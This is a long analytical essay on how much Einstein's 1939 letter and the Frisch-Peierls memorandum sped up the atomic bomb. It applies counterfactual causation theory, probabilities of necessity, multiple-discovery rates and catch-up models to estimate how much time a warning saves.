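In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, the head of the Carnegie Institution, persuaded Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee. Bush wanted to organise American scientists for a war he thought inevitable, and with France about to fall, Roosevelt agreed in less than ten minutes. The new body took over the Uranium Committee, but its early priorities also included radar and anti-submarine warfare, and Bush had not proposed it with uranium particularly in mind. It would therefore probably have existed without Einstein's letter and could have paid for uranium research.

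Much of the pressure for faster progress in early 1941 came from Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. His laboratory had just identified plutonium and soon found that it fissioned more readily than uranium-235, so a reactor might produce bomb material. Karl Compton, who was working on radar, passed Lawrence's views on to Bush and added that Briggs was moving too slowly. Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs, and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the programme.

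The reviewers, led by Karl's brother Arthur Compton, reported on 17 May. They thought the United States might have radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943 and a reactor for ships in three or four years, but no bomb before 1945. A second, engineering review on 11 July supported more research for scientific reasons but offered no prospect of immediate applications. The May forecast for the bomb was quite accurate, since the first test took place in July 1945. But Bush wanted something that would be useful soon if the country went to war, and Gosling says both reports disappointed him.

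This is a hoop test for one version of the claim about the letter. If the Uranium Committee's work had been enough to persuade the people who controlled the money, reviewers of that work should have told them by the summer of 1941 that a bomb was worth building, but the reviewers had not done so. The letter could still have mattered by keeping research going that someone else's decision later made valuable.

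### The British report

The argument that did persuade Bush began with two refugees in Birmingham, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission. In March 1940 they wrote a memorandum for the British government on what they called a "super-bomb". *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) estimated that about a pound of pure uranium-235 would be enough and would explode with the force of a thousand tons of dynamite. The estimate of the uranium needed was far too low, but it replaced the idea of an enormous device in a ship with a bomb that an aircraft could carry.

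That spring the British government set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, to find out whether such a bomb was practical. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote in its report that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief". By the end, they estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years.

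Smyth says that the British were reviewing the subject from April to July 1941 and dates the official MAUD report to 15 July. An online edition of the report places it in March. If that were right, American officials would have ignored it for months. Bush and James Conant, who by then ran the National Defense Research Committee, saw a draft in July, within days of the second disappointing American review. The official copy did not reach Conant until 3 October.

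The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, based in Birmingham, flew to the United States in late August. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* quotes his recollection that Briggs, whom he called "inarticulate and unimpressive", had put the British reports in a safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then went to Berkeley and talked to Lawrence. Holden's *The Indiscretion of Mark Oliphant* (2018) argues that Oliphant broke secrecy rules in doing so and suggests that the American project's revival may date from that meeting.

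Oliphant's importance is easy to exaggerate. Bush and Conant had the draft several weeks before he arrived, and Smyth presents his visit as prompting just one of many informal discussions. It is more plausible that he influenced Lawrence. In September, Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Conant met in Chicago and agreed that the work should go faster, and Bush soon heard the same from several people.

On 9 October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt about the British findings, the cost and the uncertainties. Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible but to come back before starting production. A third Academy review on 6 November broadly confirmed the British conclusions. It estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough would cost $50–100 million. Bush was reorganising the programme when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In March 1942 he told Roosevelt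 that a bomb was possible in 1944 if the work was sped up. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence". By the end of that year the United States had a full programme to build bombs.

### How much credit the letter deserves

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History treats Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt as the origin of the Manhattan Project, and so does Not Even Past, which calls it "nothing less than a master plan" for the project. Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been very different without the letter. He argues that something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway, and that it isn't clear the Manhattan Project needed such a committee. In his account, Bush and his allies had to take control of uranium research from the committee before the work could become serious.

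The dispute is over whether American work would have led Bush to seek a bomb programme by the end of 1941 even without the British report. The useful evidence therefore concerns what happened that year. More proof that the letter led to a committee cannot settle the dispute, because everyone already agrees that it did.

Suppose someone is undecided between A and B, with odds of 1 to 1. The probabilities in this example are invented. The July review promised no immediate applications. Suppose such a discouraging review had a 30 per cent chance if A is true and a 90 per cent chance if B is true. The likelihood ratio is one third, so the odds of A fall to 1 to 3, or a probability of 25 per cent. Bush then took the British findings to Roosevelt without waiting for the third American review. Suppose that, given the July review, this had a 40 per cent chance if A is true and an 80 per cent chance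 if B is true. The ratio is one half, so the odds of A fall to 1 to 6, or a probability of about 14 per cent.

A reader who started with an 80 per cent chance of A would end at 40 per cent after the same two updates. A critic might object that scientists reviewing a new technology nearly always hedge, so a discouraging review was quite likely on either view. If she raises the 30 per cent to 60, the undecided person ends at 25 per cent instead of 14. This disagreement is about how Academy reviewers would have written in July 1941 if the American programme had been close to persuading Bush on its own, and the arithmetic cannot settle it.

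There is also evidence for claim A. Smyth says Lawrence and Arthur Compton asked for a third review in September because of new measurements on uranium-235 and growing confidence that it could be separated. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) reviewers also began their November report with recent progress in separation. They never received the British review, so Smyth regards the two as independent evaluations. But Bush had asked Compton to examine the size of the bomb partly to check the British result, and Lawrence, one of the reviewers, had just spent time with Oliphant. The reviewers may have needed the British less than is usually thought, but they were not working in isolation.

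Even if claim B is true and the letter did not cause the decision of 1941, it may have brought the first test forward, which is a better defence than its admirers usually give. The MAUD Committee dismissed plutonium and recommended uranium-235, but the device the Americans tested in July 1945 used plutonium. The plutonium came from reactors, and the reactor research went back to Fermi and Szilard's work at Columbia, which received the $6,000 and the $40,000. This defence assumes that nobody else would have paid for that work in 1940.

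How much this matters depends on who else could have paid for the work. Gosling says that private foundations paid for most of the research on chain reactions and isotope separation in 1939 and 1940. Szilard later recalled that his group had planned to ask the committee only for official approval, which would help them raise money elsewhere. The most useful documents would be Columbia's applications to foundations and the replies, because they would show whether Fermi could have bought his graphite without the government's help.

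### Removing one warning leaves the others

The MAUD report was independent of Einstein's letter but not of warnings, so it is less of a rival explanation than it looks. Frisch and Peierls wrote that Germany might already be developing the weapon. Because no shelter would protect people against it, they argued, the best reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", and it would be too late to start once Germany had one. They urged Britain to begin production quickly, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb, and doubted that the bomb would suit Britain because it would kill so many civilians. Like Szilard, they also wanted secrecy, because they feared a rumour would give some German scientist the idea.

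This was plainly a warning by the definition used here. If the bomb would still have arrived in 1945 without Einstein's letter, that would show at most that the letter was unnecessary while another warning remained.

Even the effect of Einstein's letter alone is hard to judge. Ruzza traces the events of 1939 step by step and concludes that Szilard would have reached Roosevelt sooner or later even without it. Szilard and Einstein had also considered Charles Lindbergh as a messenger, until he gave an isolationist speech on the radio in September. When Sachs still had not seen the president late that month, they agreed to give him only about ten more days. If Einstein had refused to sign, Ruzza thinks, Szilard might have found someone else, "perhaps Fermi himself". Fermi is an odd choice, since Ruzza also says that Szilard needed a famous name to overcome the cautious impression Fermi had made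 on the Navy. The Lindbergh episode shows that Szilard was determined but could choose badly. It is reasonable to expect that he would have tried again, but "sooner or later" could mean November 1939 or the following summer.

Removing the British memorandum as well would change much more. Without it there might have been no MAUD Committee in 1940, and Bush would have had only the discouraging American reviews. Wellerstein thinks that if nothing had changed after early 1941, the United States probably would not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945. So on his account, the outcome may have depended heavily on the memorandum, which was partly a warning.

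That does not settle how much of the credit belongs to the warning, because the memorandum also contained a calculation. Some evidence suggests that if Frisch and Peierls had sent the British government only the calculation, with nothing about Germany, it would have been nearly as effective, at least in Washington. The Uranium Committee heard in April 1940 that the Germans had set aside much of a leading Berlin institute for uranium research, but it made no definite recommendations. In early 1941 Karl Compton told Bush that Germany was undoubtedly making progress, and the reviewers still couldn't promise a bomb in time. American officials had plenty of reasons to be afraid, but until July no credible group of scientists had told them that a bomb would take about two years.

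The warning may have mattered more in London. The MAUD Committee wrote that it had felt it must investigate the subject despite its members' doubts, and fear of Germany is an obvious reason to investigate an idea they doubted. But a country at war might well have looked into a powerful new explosive without the warning. British government papers from the spring of 1940 recording what officials said when they first read the memorandum would be better evidence of this than anything in the American files.

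### How records mislead

Many people who left accounts of these events had reasons to exaggerate some causes. The American government is the clearest example. Wellerstein says that many early copies of Smyth's report included a duplicate of Einstein's letter. Readers of those copies would have seen the letter as a founding document. Wellerstein thinks the government deliberately exaggerated Einstein's role because the public regarded him as a genius and a pacifist, and it was hard to object to the bomb if even he had thought it necessary. But in the report itself, Smyth says only that Sachs, "supported by a letter from Einstein", explained the matter to Roosevelt, and his closing summary of the years before Pearl Harbor does not mention Einstein.

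The individuals had their own motives. Wellerstein suggests that the story suited Einstein because it added to his influence after the war. But Einstein didn't stick to it. He called the letter a great mistake, yet according to Lanouette he also said he had only been "Leo Szilard's mailbox". Regret over the weapon might have led him to exaggerate his part out of guilt or minimise it for comfort, so neither remark helps much in measuring the letter's effect. Sachs claimed that no scientist could have sold the idea to the president. He may have been right, but he was praising his own work. Oliphant's account of the safe makes Briggs look foolish and Oliphant's own journey look necessary, but Smyth separately confirms how the British draft reached Bush.

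Officials also tend to record who signed a request rather than who wanted it. In Smyth's account, Briggs thought an impartial review was desirable and asked Bush to arrange the one held in the spring of 1941. In Gosling's account, Bush asked for it after Lawrence and Karl Compton had complained about Briggs. Both could be true if Briggs made the formal request under pressure. But a historian who had read only Smyth's account would credit Briggs with a review that his critics had brought about.

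Even careful official histories have limits. Smyth belonged to the uranium section he was describing. Hewlett and Anderson (1962) used classified files to write *The New World*, a history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb programme, but the commission's officials could alter the text. Independent writers can be misled by hindsight. AIP cautions that Richard Rhodes, in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, on which many popular accounts rely, sometimes judges the early pace of support too harshly because he looks ahead to later events. A $6,000 grant seems absurdly small to anyone who knows what the Manhattan Project became, but in 1939 even Fermi, whose experiments it would help to pay for, thought an atomic bomb unlikely.

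Documents written before the outcome deserve the most weight, because their writers did not yet have a result to take credit for or apologise for. Roosevelt's reply to Einstein and Briggs's report of the first grant, for example, both predate the atomic bomb. The OpenAI founders' emails that became trial exhibits have a similar advantage over later interviews. But people also write letters and emails to impress, recruit or reassure, so it helps to ask what the writer wanted from the recipient.

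Agreement between accounts can also be weaker evidence than it appears. Ruzza cites Gosling, as well as Hewlett and Anderson, for the government's early support of uranium research, so when all three accounts give the same date, they may be relying on one memorandum. If so, someone who multiplied the odds once for each book would be counting the same evidence three times.

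## Allowing for causes that would have done the same work

Complete records would show how Einstein's letter led to the Uranium Committee, but not whether a committee would have existed anyway. Ruzza thinks Szilard would have reached Roosevelt sooner or later without Einstein. If so, the letter caused the committee even though a similar one would have formed without it. Both can be true because a cause doesn't have to be necessary for its result.

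Under the common *but-for test*, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. A warning therefore caused a programme if there would have been no programme without the warning. The test gives the right answer in most everyday cases, but it fails when another cause would have produced the same result.

### Two ways the test fails

In *overdetermination*, two causes act together and either would have been enough. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either match alone would burn down the whole forest. If the first arsonist had stayed at home, the forest would still have burned, so by the but-for test he did not cause the fire. The same is true of the second arsonist, so the test implies that neither of them caused it.

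In *preemption*, one cause acts first and keeps another from acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, who sees A pull the trigger, does not fire. The dictator would have died even if A had stayed at home, yet A, not B, killed him.

Preemption is probably the more common problem with warnings, because people who hear that someone has already alerted the government have less reason to do it themselves. In late September 1939, for example, Szilard and Wigner decided to give Sachs only about ten more days to see the president before they sent someone else. Sachs's visit on 11 October preempted that second warning, which is a possible *replacement cause*, meaning an event that would have produced the same decision later if the actual cause had not.

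Real cases can be hard to classify as preemption or overdetermination. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, remarks that the exact meaning of both terms tends to remain elusive. In the autumn of 1941, Bush heard from several people that uranium work should go faster. Perhaps any one of them would have been enough to convince him, or perhaps the British draft had already done so and the rest added nothing.

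### How philosophers repair the test

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that a cause need only be linked to its effect by a chain of events, each of which would not have happened but for the one before. A's bullet would not have been in the air if she had not taken aim. By the time it was in the air, B had stood down, so the dictator would not have died without that bullet. These steps link A to the death, but no such chain links B to it.

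The argument works only if we hold the past fixed when we imagine that there was no bullet. Someone might object that if there had been no bullet, A would not have fired, so B would have. Lewis excludes this reasoning, which he calls *backtracking*, because it also changes earlier events.

Lewis's chains do not cover every case. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first while Billy's is still in the air. Billy's rock would break the bottle however late we removed Suzy's, so the last link of her chain fails the test. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis credits L. A. Paul with the simple improvement of asking whether the effect would have happened later or not at all without the cause. The bottle would have broken slightly later without Suzy's throw, but at the same moment without Billy's. Lewis then broadened the test to count any substantial pattern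 in which changes to the cause alter whether, when or how the effect happens.

On Lewis's account, very many things count as causes. He acknowledges that a poisoned man's dinner may slow the poison and so affect the time of his death, and that even a distant planet has a minute effect on the flight of Suzy's rock. He replies that we can ignore differences that are small compared with the others. That seems right, but it means that whether we count something as a cause depends mostly on the size of the difference it makes. For warnings about a technology, that is how much they sped up its development.

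Halpern and Pearl take another approach. They write down a model of the case, with a variable for each relevant event and an equation for how each variable depends on the others. Roughly, C is an actual cause of E if three conditions hold:

1. Both C and E happened.
2. E depends on C when we set some of the other variables to suitable values, even values they did not really have. These settings must not interfere with the process that actually produced E.
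3. C contains nothing irrelevant. Lighting a match while sneezing does not count as the cause of a fire, because lighting the match is enough.

For the arsonists, we suppose that the second man never dropped his match. The fire then depends on the first man, so he is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. If we suppose that Billy did not throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it doesn't meet the second condition. That condition requires the bottle to break in the case where Suzy does not throw, even when we restore any of the intermediate events to what they really were. In reality Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle, and with no throw from Suzy and no hit from Billy, the bottle survives.

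The model gives this answer only if it includes a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. If it records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy are indistinguishable. Halpern and Pearl compare this to a court deciding which of two gunmen killed a victim, where useful evidence might be the side on which the bullet entered. The equivalent for a warning is evidence of which argument reached the person who decided. Roosevelt's letter to Einstein about the new committee is such evidence, unlike a list of everybody who was worried about uranium in 1939.

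No definition has settled the matter. Halpern later made his stricter in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), but wrote there that he knew of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. Under the stricter version, the two matches that could each have burned the forest are together the cause, and each is only part of it. The answer also depends on the choice of variables, and *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) concludes that judgements of actual causation are therefore subjective. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. Two historians who disagree about Einstein's letter can at least write down their models and find the equation on which they differ.

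### Being a cause and changing the date

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for judging acceleration, because a preempting warning can be the real cause of a programme and make almost no difference to when it started. If a second messenger would have persuaded Roosevelt in November 1939, then Sachs and the letter caused the committee but brought it forward by only about a month. To estimate how much a preempting warning changed the date, we need to estimate how much later the replacement cause would have acted.

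Halpern and Pearl make the same distinction. They describe a version of the bottle story in which Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle being broken at the end, although it would have been broken by then without her throw. So they reject the idea that something is a cause because it hastens or delays an effect.

Halpern and Pearl discuss an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest too wet to burn in May, when there are electrical storms. More storms come in June, and the forest catches fire. By the but-for test the rain caused the June fire, but it seems absurd to say that rain caused the forest to burn. Halpern and Pearl say that the rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than in May, but did not cause there to be a fire. Similarly, a warning could be a cause of a bomb being built in 1945 rather than 1946 without being a cause of there being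 atomic bombs. Much of the argument over Einstein's letter seems to be between people considering whether it affected when the bomb was built and people considering whether it caused there to be a bomb at all.

### The probability of necessity

These definitions give a yes or a no, but historians are usually uncertain about what would have happened. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity*, or PN, as the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both did in fact happen. Under two assumptions, it has a simple formula:

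PN = 1 − P(outcome without warning) / P(outcome with warning)

Suppose a government starts a programme with probability 0.9 if it receives a warning and 0.6 if it does not, and the warning never prevents a programme. Then PN is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or one third. Of 100 histories that are alike in everything anyone could have known before the warning, 60 would include a programme without the warning and 90 would include one with it. Those 90 are the 60 that would have had a programme anyway and 30 that needed the warning. Since there was a programme, our history is one of the 90, and the chance that it is one of the 30 is one third.

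This third is the chance that the programme needed the warning, not the share of the work the warning did or the share of time it saved. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk of a disease before holding someone responsible, because a ratio above two makes PN greater than one half. Here the ratio is 1.5, so the warning would not meet that standard.

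Someone deciding whether to give a warning needs instead what Tian and Pearl call the *probability of sufficiency*, the probability that the warning would produce a programme in a case where there was no warning and no programme. The warning would have produced a programme in 30 of the 40 histories without one, so this probability is three quarters. The same warning can therefore be very likely to start a programme where there would otherwise be none, even if it was probably not needed where a programme exists.

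PN also depends on how the outcome is worded. If the outcome is a programme by the end of 1939, with probabilities of 0.9 with the warning and 0.3 without, PN is two thirds. If the outcome is a programme by the end of 1941, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, PN is only about 5 per cent. Both can be true of a warning that brought forward a programme that would probably have started by the end of 1941 anyway. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends PN from yes-or-no outcomes to ordered ones, which would suit a programme that could start early, late or never.

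### When the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the warning never prevents the outcome. This is doubtful, since a frightened government might decide to leave a technology alone. In the example, 10 of the 100 histories with a warning have no programme. If the warning prevented a programme in all 10, only 50 histories would have had one either way, and the other 40 of the 90 with a programme would not have had one without the warning. PN would then be 44 per cent instead of 33. Tian and Pearl prove that, without this assumption, the formula gives only a minimum for PN.

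The other assumption is that there is no *confounding*, meaning that nothing causes both the warning and the outcome. Suppose someone estimates the two probabilities by comparing 100 technologies that drew warnings with 100 that did not. Governments started programmes for 90 of the first group and 60 of the second, so the formula again gives one third. But suppose 80 of the technologies with warnings looked promising beforehand, compared with only 20 of the others, and that governments ignore warnings, fund every promising technology and fund half of the rest. They would then start 80 + 10 = 90 programmes in the first group and 20 + 40 = 60 in the second, as observed. The true PN is zero, and the formula gives one third because people tend to warn about promising technologies.

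Tian and Pearl give a correction for this:

corrected PN = simple PN + [P(outcome among unwarned cases) − P(outcome if nobody had warned in any case)] / P(warning and outcome)

Among the unwarned technologies, the probability of a programme is 0.60. If nobody had warned about any of the 200 technologies, half of which are promising, the probability across all of them would be 0.75. Warnings and programmes occur together in 90 of the 200 cases, a proportion of 0.45. The correction is therefore (0.60 − 0.75)/0.45 = −1/3, which exactly cancels the false result.

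Confounding can also hide a real effect. People sometimes warn a government because it is ignoring a technology. For example, the Navy's lukewarm response to Fermi in March 1939 may have been one reason Szilard wanted to go to the president. Ignored technologies are less likely than average to get funding without a warning, so comparing them with technologies nobody warned about makes warnings look less necessary than they were.

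The corrected formula requires an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had warned, which is the point in dispute. A medical researcher can get this estimate from an experiment, but a historian can't experiment on a president's decisions about uranium. She has to judge the 0.6 directly for the case at hand, holding the war, the physicists and the officials fixed. This avoids confounding from differences between cases, but her estimate is only as good as her evidence about who else would have acted.

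### Why shares of credit need not add up to 100 per cent

When a technology has jointly necessary causes, giving more credit to one does not leave less for the others, though people often divide the credit as if it did. In Halpern and Pearl's second version of the arson story, a single match would die out, and the forest burns only because both men dropped one. Each match now passes the but-for test and has a PN of 100 per cent. The two figures can add up to 200 per cent because each compares the actual fire with a different imagined history.

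The atomic bomb needed both the discovery of fission and a government willing to pay for enormous plants. Similarly, if Einstein's letter worked only because there was a war, the letter and the war could each account for close to 100 per cent of the Manhattan Project. Someone who argues that the war accounts for 80 per cent, and that the letter can therefore account for no more than 20, has assumed that the two were alternatives. When several causes are each sufficient, their shares can instead add up to zero, as in the earlier example of three physicists whose letters would each have been enough.

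The total therefore can't be used to check the individual figures. Halpern and Pearl point out that when either match was enough, mentioning one of them is a reasonable explanation of the fire, but when the forest needed both, an investigator who heard about only one would still have to ask how it could have burned down. An account of the bomb that goes straight from the letter to the Manhattan Project similarly leaves readers to ask how the letter could have been enough.

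### Simultaneous discovery as evidence

The most important figure in the formula is the probability of the outcome without the warning. One source of evidence for it is how often different people do the same thing independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on a single inventor.

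Robert Merton extended this in 1961 in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery". Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), reports that Merton counted 261 cases and observed that people had been arriving at the idea of multiple discovery independently since at least the early nineteenth century. Merton argued that multiples are the normal pattern in science, and that many apparent singletons are multiples in which rivals dropped their work once they heard the result. Because of this preemption, a search for duplicates will miss many of the people who could have replaced the discoverer.

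According to the companion paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. But a warning can itself draw their attention, so a physicist who starts work on uranium because of Szilard's warnings is not evidence that the work would have happened without them.

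Lists like these show that duplication is possible but not how common it is, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to find the rate. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 scientists and mathematicians about being "anticipated". Of these, 63 per cent said it had happened to them at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that separate teams had worked on the same problem in 2.9 per cent of cases, using a database where nearly all researchers on protein structure deposit their results before publication. The rate among American patents is far lower, at roughly 0.02 per cent.

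How long a replacement would take is harder to measure, because the people who could have found a result independently usually stop looking once it is public. According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, most of the duplicates on Ogburn and Thomas's list came within the same decade, which is little help when the question is about months. Clancy's rough estimate is that if somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing an idea in any given year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody does so within twenty years.

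Clancy thinks this is misleading for important ideas, because more people pursue them. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the annual chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the probability of a twenty-year gap falls to 12 per cent, but there is still a 59 per cent chance that nobody makes the discovery within five years, which would be a long time in a war. Clancy concludes that there is a lot of redundancy in ideas that people can see will be big, and that ideas are vulnerable when their importance becomes clear only afterwards.

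### Abelson and the discovery of fission

Nobody expected fission. Pearson (2015) recounts in *On the belated discovery of fission* that Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934, but Hahn and Strassmann did not discover fission until December 1938. For more than four years, capable physicists and chemists did the right kind of experiment but missed the result.

Lawrence gave a very different estimate, that the Americans would have discovered fission within a few weeks. He based it on the work of Philip Abelson, a student of Luis Alvarez at Berkeley. AIP says the two had been bombarding uranium with neutrons but had not identified the products, and that they began their own research on fission within days of hearing the news. If Lawrence was right, Hahn and Strassmann preempted Abelson, and removing them from history would barely have delayed the bomb.

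The four missed years make "a few weeks" look optimistic, since Abelson too might have misread his results. But they don't refute it, because the chance of discovery varied from year to year, and by the end of 1938 several groups had the equipment and were close to the answer. A realistic estimate might allow for several months, with a small chance of a much longer wait. That would still be far shorter than the wait implied by a general rate of 2 or 3 per cent a year. When somebody can name the replacement and describe what he was working with, that evidence should count for much more than the average rate. The same applies to the later question of whether other researchers would have found the scaling laws of deep learning.

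### From a discovery to a weapon

After January 1939 anyone who understood fission could see that it might be important, so any one warning about it should have had plenty of possible replacements. To some extent this was true. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum in March 1940, about seven months after Einstein signed his letter, in another country and for another government. The two documents were versions of the same warning, much as Hahn and Abelson were rivals for the same discovery.

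Social scientists have argued for decades about what counts as two people having the same idea, as INSEAD Knowledge recounts. Einstein's letter and the Frisch-Peierls memorandum were equivalent as warnings, but only the memorandum argued that the bomb could be small. American reviewers did not endorse a comparable conclusion until November 1941, twenty months after Frisch and Peierls wrote theirs, and by then the British had already persuaded Vannevar Bush. No American equivalent of the calculation appeared in that time, even though the same physics was available to everyone and there was a strong motive to look.

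The step from an idea to a programme is harder still to replace. Abelson needed a laboratory, a neutron source and some uranium, which groups in several countries also had. A bomb programme needed a government that would spend tens of millions of dollars on separating uranium before anyone had proved the bomb would work. Very few people could make that decision, and they took advice from overlapping groups of scientists, so a doubt that stopped one of them could easily have stopped the rest. So the fact that fission would have been found within months is no reason to think the money would have come as quickly. Better evidence comes from officials who faced the same choice without Einstein's letter. In March 1939 the US Navy did little more than express interest, while a year later the British government set up the MAUD Committee.

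## Converting influence on decisions into time saved

A warning that brought a decision forward by years may have saved much less time than that, because a programme that starts later can move faster. The programme may also have to wait for something the decision doesn't affect.

In an invented example, a chemist warns her government in month 0 that a neighbouring country may be building a new weapon. The government immediately starts its own programme, which tests a working weapon in month 66. We want to know when the test would have taken place if the chemist had kept quiet.

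### The start shift

Suppose two other things could have led to the same decision. A colleague of the chemist might have gone to the government, or the government's spies might have reported on the neighbour. A historian of the case judges that the colleague would have succeeded at a rate of 0.3 a year and the spies at a rate of 0.2. If the two are independent, their rates add up, so replacement causes arrive at a rate λ of 0.5 a year. If that rate stays constant, then:

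average wait = 1/λ

chance of no replacement within t years = e^(−λt)

The average wait is two years, so the expected start shift is 24 months. The chance that nothing replaces the warning within four years is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. Half of the possible waits are shorter than about 17 months, but a few very long ones raise the average.

The rate has to be annual, which is easy to get wrong. If the 2 to 3 per cent risk in Clancy's estimate covers a two-year project rather than a single year, the chance of a twenty-year gap rises from 54–67 per cent to 74–82 per cent.

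Mathematicians call arrivals of this kind a Poisson process. A blog post, *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), applies the model to proofs of a theorem. It states the assumption that the expected number of proofs in the next year doesn't depend on how long people have been trying or how many proofs have already appeared, which implies that the theorem never gets easier to prove.

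A constant rate is a bad assumption for a technology whose costs are falling, because a start becomes more likely every year. Suppose the rate in the chemist's case begins at 0.5 and rises steadily by 0.5 a year. The average wait falls from 24 months to about 13, and the chance of no replacement within four years falls from 14 per cent to about one in 400. Known future events also shorten the wait. If the neighbour will test its weapon in month 24 and the test would certainly make the government act, the wait cannot exceed 24 months, and its average is about 15 months at the original constant rate.

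The rate can also fall. Clancy points out that a missed discovery may become less likely as science moves on to other things. He also quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems, but the Cold War kept them apart from the Americans. A replacement cause therefore has to be able to reach the person who decides.

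The assumption of independence is also doubtful. An official who didn't believe the colleague would probably not believe the spies either, so a long wait is more likely than the formula implies.

We can rarely get the rate from historical records. Merton noted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. We therefore don't know how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Warnings have the same problem, because people who tried to alert a government and failed often leave little trace. The 0.5 is a judgement about named people and what they were doing, so it needs a range.

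### Catch-up

If the chemist's government had started in month 24, it would have had better instruments and could have read two more years of published research. Suppose its scientists could then have produced the weapon's fuel in 48 months, compared with 60 for the programme that started in month 0. The fuel would have been ready in month 72, which is 12 months late rather than 24. They would have recovered half of the delay, and if nothing else held up the weapon, a start shift of two years would become a finish shift of one:

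finish shift = start shift × (1 − share of the delay recovered)

It is hard to estimate how much of a change in timing lasts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers what would happen if a leading AI laboratory stopped making its training runs bigger for a while. In one simple model, the laboratory later catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old pace and never makes up the lost time. The post puts the truth somewhere in between but leaves open where. One reason it gives against full catch-up is that people learn by doing, so a very large training run goes better if the laboratory did one a tenth of the size the year before.

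Technologies seem to rarely catch up completely after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for a pause with an outside cause followed by fast growth back to the old trend, and finds no good example. The closest is the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. Engines kept improving during and after the war, and once private buyers could get jet engines, the record rose very quickly for two years. But it didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed.

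This is useful evidence against assuming that a late starter recovers all the lost time, but it is weaker evidence about partial recovery. A programme that makes up one year out of two, spread over four years of work, would be hard to notice on most of those graphs. The graphs also show pauses in technologies that people were already developing, whereas the missing warning in our example delays the start of development. The post suggests that a ban drives away investors and students, but a government that hasn't started yet has no staff to lose.

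Late starters can also copy whoever is ahead of them. If the neighbour has already built the weapon, the chemist's government may be able to recover most of a delay by stealing or imitating the design. If her government would have been first, starting late still gives it better tools, but there is no design to copy.

The gap between the first and second developers to finish is a poor measure of how much the first sped things up, because the first one's success may have hurried the second. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better one seven months later. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Ben Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up this kind of work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. If DeepMind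 would have been next in any case, without GPT-3 the world would have waited about 13 months longer for a model that good, rather than seven. GPT-3 was a demonstration rather than a warning, but the same calculation applies to warnings.

### Binding constraints

A technology is finished only when its last necessary input is ready. That input is the *binding constraint*, and speeding up any of the others saves no time.

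The chemist's weapon needs a design, a special fuel and a control instrument. The government's programme produces the design and the fuel. A civilian company is developing the instrument for airliners, and the company's progress doesn't depend on the warning. For simplicity, we assume that assembly takes no time.

| Input | Ready without the warning | Ready with the warning | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
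| Design | Month 60 | Month 48 | 12 |
| Fuel | Month 72 | Month 60 | 12 |
| Instrument | Month 66 | Month 66 | 0 |
| **Finished weapon** | **Month 72** | **Month 66** | **6** |

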